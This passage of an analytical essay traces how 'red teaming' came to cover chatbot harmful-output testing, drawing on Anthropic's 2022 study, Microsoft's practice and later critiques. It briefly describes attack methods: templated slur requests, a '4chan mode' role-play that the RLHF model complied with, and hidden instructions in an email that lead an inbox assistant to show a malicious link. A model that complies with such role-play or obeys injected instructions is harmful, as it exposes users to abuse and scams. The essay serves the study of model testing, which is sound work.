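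For ratings on the scale from 0 to 4, kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. When the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as "yes" and the rest as "no", it rose to 0.49. If raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.49 means they agreed about 75% of the time. Leaving out the attacker raised kappa to 0.55, so the attackers judged their own work somewhat differently from the reviewers. Ganguli and colleagues call the agreement "poor to fair".

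Bai and colleagues found something similar when Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had already compared. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The sample included comparisons of helpfulness, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it was unusually hard. Even so, the preference model was trained on judgments that the researchers often did not share.

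Leaving "harmful" undefined probably contributed to the disagreement, but it also let workers report harms that nobody at Anthropic had listed. The reviewers labelled the 1,000 conversations using 20 topic labels, and discrimination, hate speech and "Other" were among the most common. Among the five most frequent topics, attacks that sought non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, succeeded relatively often. The researchers were also surprised to find a small group of attacks about animal abuse.

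### Who the attackers were and what they missed

About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. The statistical controls suggest that these prolific workers did not distort the comparison between chatbots, but the controls cannot show what attacks a broader group would have thought of. About two-thirds of the 115 workers who answered a survey had a college degree, twice the share in the US population.

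Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some workers saved effort by reusing templates, such as a request for an insulting term that starts with a given letter and refers to a given group. A worker could produce dozens of attacks by changing the letter and the group, so the total of 38,961 attacks overstates their variety.

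Workers asked the chatbot how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, but someone without training in weapons or chemistry cannot tell whether the answer would work. Nobody asked for malicious computer code, although the models had been trained on code. Anthropic's staff also found that the RLHF model complied when they asked it to play a malevolent character, for instance in "4chan mode", named after a web forum known for offensive posts. The published data does not include this kind of attack.

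Ganguli and colleagues suggest bringing in specialist organisations. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month Anthropic's data came out. But experts have blind spots too, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that choosing people for their research or experience favoured those with higher education and industry careers. Crowdworkers can better show what a persistent member of the public can get a model to say, while experts can better judge whether a technical answer is dangerous.

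### Looking after the workers

The researchers followed the advice of Trust & Safety professionals they interviewed. They warned workers clearly about the material, let them avoid any subject they found upsetting and encouraged them to take breaks. They were more careful with the reviewers, who had to read other people's attacks, and let them preview each conversation and skip it. All the reviewers came from Upwork and shared a chat channel with the researchers. Anthropic paid them at least $20 an hour, regardless of how much they read.

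Reviewers reported little distress. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". These figures come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 reviewers, so they would leave out anyone who found the work unpleasant and stopped. The study had an informal ethical review inside Anthropic.

### Publishing the attacks

Anthropic published the conversations, with the ratings and scores, after removing text that looked like personal information. The collection is several times the size of the BAD dataset, and Ganguli and colleagues believed it was the only public set of attacks on a model trained with RLHF for safety. Few others could afford to repeat the work, because the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

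But anyone could use the released data to train a more harmful model, much as an independent researcher had done with posts from 4chan in June 2022. The conversations might also expose weaknesses in chatbots already in use, or give the press embarrassing quotations. Ganguli and colleagues consulted academics and people from three companies that ran language models, who on balance favoured release. The team did not release the preference model.

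Ganguli and colleagues were uneasy about having made this decision largely on their own. Most organisations have good reasons to keep such findings private, and they wanted researchers from different fields to agree on norms for testing and for publishing the results. Their open questions included who should attack the model, what instructions to give them and what counts as a successful attack.

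### How much the instructions matter

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took up the question about instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. Anthropic's 2022 instructions were among the most open-ended.

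They then took five real sets of instructions for human testers, including Anthropic's and the one from the BAD study. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only "physical harm" and the most detailed asked for instructions for making a particular poison. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another language model judged the 20,812 usable results.

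Attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. The rate was 21.7% with worked examples and 14.4% without them. Short and long instructions both led to higher success rates than medium-length ones. More detail about the risk lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%, but the most detailed version had the highest success rate for psychological harm. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, not much less than the factor of about 1.31 for changing the target model.

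Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may trigger refusals. The evidence on both is weak. The researchers controlled which harm the instructions named and in how much detail, but the definitions and examples came with the original five sets, which differed in many other ways. The finding about definitions is also the least certain statistically (p = 0.042). A stronger attacking model produced the same main patterns, but no people took part, and human testers may respond differently to a definition.

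If the result carries over to people, Anthropic's decision not to define harm may have increased the number of successful attacks. That would make its success rate harder to compare with one from an exercise that did define harm. Feffer and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports such a rate also publish or at least describe the instructions. Ganguli and colleagues had published theirs.

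## How the meaning changed, and the dispute over the word

By the end of 2022, "red teaming" could mean breaking into a company's network or questioning a chatbot to get harmful output, such as insults. The two practices differ in most practical respects. CSET notes in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* that red teaming an AI system might involve no hacking.

| | Security sense | Harmful-output sense |
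|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour testers imitate | A hostile attacker | A hostile user or an ordinary one |
| What they attack | A whole system, including software, networks and staff | Usually the model, through its prompts |
| What counts as success | Access, data or control that an attacker should not have | A reply that a person or a classifier judges harmful |
| What the exercise delivers | An account of how the testers got in and what they reached | A collection of prompts and replies, often with a success rate |
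| What repair follows | Usually a specific fix, such as changed code or access settings | Further training, filters or new instructions, which make the failure rarer |

A tester who opens a confidential file has proved that outsiders can reach it, and can usually open it again. But a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently the next time. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that after one harmful reply, testers still don't know how likely the prompt is to work again, why it worked, or which other prompts would do the same.

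### Benchmarks and success rates

Both kinds of red teaming differ from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. It measures harms that are already defined. Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teams to look for harms that nobody has defined yet, and at Microsoft other teams run the benchmarks. In one operation, the red team gave a language model a list of persuasion tactics and connected it to speech software to find out whether the combination could talk people into a scam. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), likewise treats red teaming as an adaptive complement to fixed tests.

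In practice, red teaming can easily become benchmarking. A published collection of attacks becomes a benchmark once someone runs it unchanged on a new model. Success rates also look like benchmark scores, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming studies often compare them when they shouldn't. A comparison is valid only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Comparing rates that estimate different quantities is like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

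One problem is that an attack's reported success rate depends on how many times it is tried. Suppose each try has an independent 1% chance of success. Trying the attack once per request gives a success rate of about 1%. Trying it 50 times per request and counting any success gives 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, for the same attack on the same model.

### Three failures from 2022

Perez and colleagues found failures that count under one sense of red teaming but not the other. In their simplest test, the model sometimes replied offensively to small talk. Someone who asks about hobbies and gets an insult has not attacked anything, so a security team would have no adversary to imitate and no break-in to report. In the harmful-output sense, the insult is a clear failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone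 sets out to extract it.

When the chatbot repeats a private mobile number from its training text, it fails in both senses. An outsider has obtained personal data from the system, and the reply can harm the number's owner even if the person asking was not hostile.

When the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own, it revealed no secret, because hospitals publish their numbers, so a security team could reasonably close the case. But callers who expect to reach somebody else may take up a line that patients need. A classifier for offensive language would also miss the reply, because it is polite. Perez and colleagues found such replies only because they searched for phone numbers.

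### The argument for one word

The argument below for using the same word for both activities is a reconstruction. Nobody puts it in quite this form, but Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) come close in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which calls AI red teaming a specialised development of the security practice.

1. Both practices look for failures before release by trying to cause them.
2. A chatbot's failures show in what it writes.
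3. So harmful replies are a chatbot's vulnerabilities, and searching for them is red teaming.

One objection to using "red teaming" for tests that imitate ordinary users is that those users are not adversaries. Someone making small talk isn't trying to beat the chatbot. Car makers crash cars into walls to find failures, but nobody calls this red teaming, because a wall is not an opponent. The reply is that the tester can be an adversary even when the imitated user is not. Unlike a wall, a red model trained by reinforcement learning shifts towards questions that defeat the target. Microsoft's team names an "actor" for each test, who may be a scammer or a typical chatbot user.

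That reply justifies the search, but the harder testers search, the less their questions resemble what ordinary people ask. Perez et al.'s most successful red model kept asking about invisibility, so its success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would get an offensive response.

**The surrounding system is overlooked.** Some failures of an AI product never appear in its text. Microsoft's testers found a video-processing application that relied on an outdated software component. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video file to make the server contact internal resources that outsiders cannot reach. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system or exploiting its ordinary software, and none of the security papers reported exploiting an AI component.

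People who defend using one word for both kinds of testing can answer that this objection is about incomplete tests. The chatbots of 2022 could do little except reply, so testing their replies covered a good deal of what could go wrong. Companies have since connected models to email, databases and other tools, and both kinds of failure can now occur in the same attack. A scammer can send an email with hidden instructions, and an assistant that summarises the inbox may obey them and show its user a malicious link, which makes the harmful output one step in an ordinary attack. This supports testing for both kinds of failure together, but it also means that testing replies alone is no longer enough.

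There is no agreed test for whether a model's output is harmful. Raters in the Anthropic study often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, whereas people seldom disagree about whether a password was stolen. Weidinger and colleagues offer a partial solution. They had 225 people attack a model in 8,360 conversations, each aimed at breaking one rule of a written safety policy. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two points or more, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. For hate speech and stereotypes, the researchers mostly chose annotators from the group being targeted, and report that this made the ratings more sensitive.

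The procedure produces a usable decision and records the disagreement. It doesn't settle who should write the policy. More sensitive ratings are better only if the affected group's judgement should get extra weight, as Weidinger and colleagues think it should.

Developers can't patch a language model's flaws one by one, as they can with ordinary software bugs. Microsoft's video application became safer when its developers updated the faulty component and isolated it from the network. When a chatbot insults someone, they have no comparable line of code to correct. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will elicit it.

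Sinha and colleagues reply that ordinary security has unpatchable flaws too. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that networks use to direct internet traffic is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Defenders block the attacks they know about and add layers of protection that make new ones harder to carry out. This is a good answer to the problem of deliberate attackers, who may give up if an attack is more trouble than it is worth. It does much less for ordinary users who get an insult by accident, because they are not attempting an attack and what matters to them is how often the failure happens.

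I think these objections weaken the argument for using one word but do not defeat it. Harmful replies can be vulnerabilities, but calling them that does not settle how to measure or repair them.

### How Microsoft widened its definition

Security professionals at Microsoft also adopted the wider meaning. In August 2023, Microsoft called AI red teaming "an umbrella term for probing both security and RAI outcomes". RAI, or "responsible AI", includes fairness and harmful content. The company said that its testers now considered ordinary users as well as malicious ones. Before Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, dozens of security and responsible-AI specialists spent hundreds of hours testing the whole search product, and others separately tested GPT-4, the model it used.

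*Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (Ray, 2024), a feature article for Microsoft, describes how the team changed. It began with cybersecurity experts, while Forough Poursabzi led a separate group of researchers who studied whether generative AI could harm people, including through flaws its makers had overlooked. The groups combined and added, among others, a linguist, a neuroscientist and a national security specialist. By 2024 the members spoke 17 languages between them.

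The team also moved beyond application security. By 2024 it was devoting a growing share of its operations to finding harmful content, though it still tested for stolen data, leaked passwords and attackers running their own code on a server. Of the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues chose to publish, four concern harmful content or misuse, and one, the video application, is a conventional security case. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, only 24% of the tested products were models, while 45% were apps and features, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for AI assistants.

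President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI also included "harmful or discriminatory outputs" in its definition of AI red teaming, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Too vague, or too narrow?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined 104 research papers and six publicly reported exercises, including both 2022 studies. The exercises differed in who the testers were, what they looked for, how long they had and what they published. Only three came with public examples of the harmful behaviour the testers found. None of the six led to a decision not to release the model, though this means less for the 2022 studies, which were research experiments rather than release reviews.

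The researchers concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater", a display of safety that reassures people more than it protects them. They still accepted red teaming as a "big-tent" idea, and found that every exercise had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Because they worked from public documents, they may not have seen better work that companies did in private. Their evidence is strong on the lack of common standards, but weaker on whether the testing made products safer.

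Feffer and colleagues also sorted the 104 papers by kind of risk. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with risks the researchers consider undisputed, such as leaks of private information. Another 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither. They think disputed risks get too much attention, but acknowledge that the boundary between the two kinds is less clear than these counts suggest.

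Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the practice has become too narrow. They see red teaming as critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds a system, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data collection, development and use until the system is retired. Testing a finished model for bad replies is a small part of this. Their argument presents no new data and relies heavily on the military tradition of challenging a plan's assumptions, which Canton Ferrer had also invoked at Facebook. A security team that tests only finished systems would also fall short of their standard.

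The two criticisms are compatible, because people apply the word to many different exercises and a large share of them examine a single model. There is also a commercial reason to keep the word. In the blog post *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, a developer who had marketed automated testing tools under that name admits that the term "borrows credibility from cybersecurity".

### What practitioners mean by it

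In interviews, practitioners used the word differently depending on where they worked. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, spoke to 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming generative AI. Two who worked for outside testing firms described simulating hackers to find security flaws. Five others emphasised preventing harmful content, and one of them, a risk management expert, compared the job to internet content moderation done in advance. The comparison fits Anthropic's 2022 study, whose researchers had consulted Trust & Safety professionals. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces today's public red teaming exercises partly to content moderation and partly to security.

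One interviewee's comparison can't show how common that view is, and Ren and colleagues had excluded people whose testing did not concern harm to users. More troubling, interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were protecting. One said teenagers, and another only the customers of the company's shopping platform. Few had drawn on research with actual users, so they were often guessing when they imitated an ordinary user.

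Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had created or reused red teaming datasets. Twenty described the work as searching the enormous space of possible prompts to find many varied failures efficiently. The other two treated it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction, against labels fixed in advance. One of them said their team's study of users provoking a chatbot could count as red teaming but was also ordinary hate-speech research. Another interviewee dated the red teaming of language models to ChatGPT's release in late 2022, months after the two papers that had established the usage.

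Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the split to training in different disciplines. This fits poorly, because 14 of the 22 participants described themselves as specialists in language models or language processing, and only two took the view the researchers associate with that field. A simpler explanation for the near-absence of the security sense is that the researchers did not select participants for work on security exploits, and 15 of the 22 were doctoral students. The interviews do show what the word means to many people who build the datasets. Nineteen participants worked only with single prompts, so their idea of the task largely excluded even the longer conversations of the 2022 studies.

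### Keeping different experts together

The best defence of the broad term is that somebody should look at all of a system's risks before customers get it, as Siva Kumar told Ray. He called security, responsible AI and AI safety "different facets of the same coin". A security specialist may notice that an assistant can leak a user's files but not know how it should answer someone who is thinking about suicide. For that kind of test, Microsoft's team works with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

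Sinha and colleagues make a similar case from the security side. Some of them, including Feffer, also co-wrote the 2024 criticism. To address the vagueness, they propose bringing AI red teaming under the established rules of security work, such as written agreements on what testers may do and procedures for reporting flaws. They reject proposals for separate AI reporting centres and bug bounties, arguing that attackers take the easiest route, whether the flaw is in the model or the software. This argument is persuasive about attackers, but it doesn't cover harm to ordinary users, such as the person who asked about hobbies.

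All this supports mixed teams more than it supports using a single word for safety and security tests. A mixed team can still report which kind of test it ran, as Microsoft's does when it counts its operations under safety or security.
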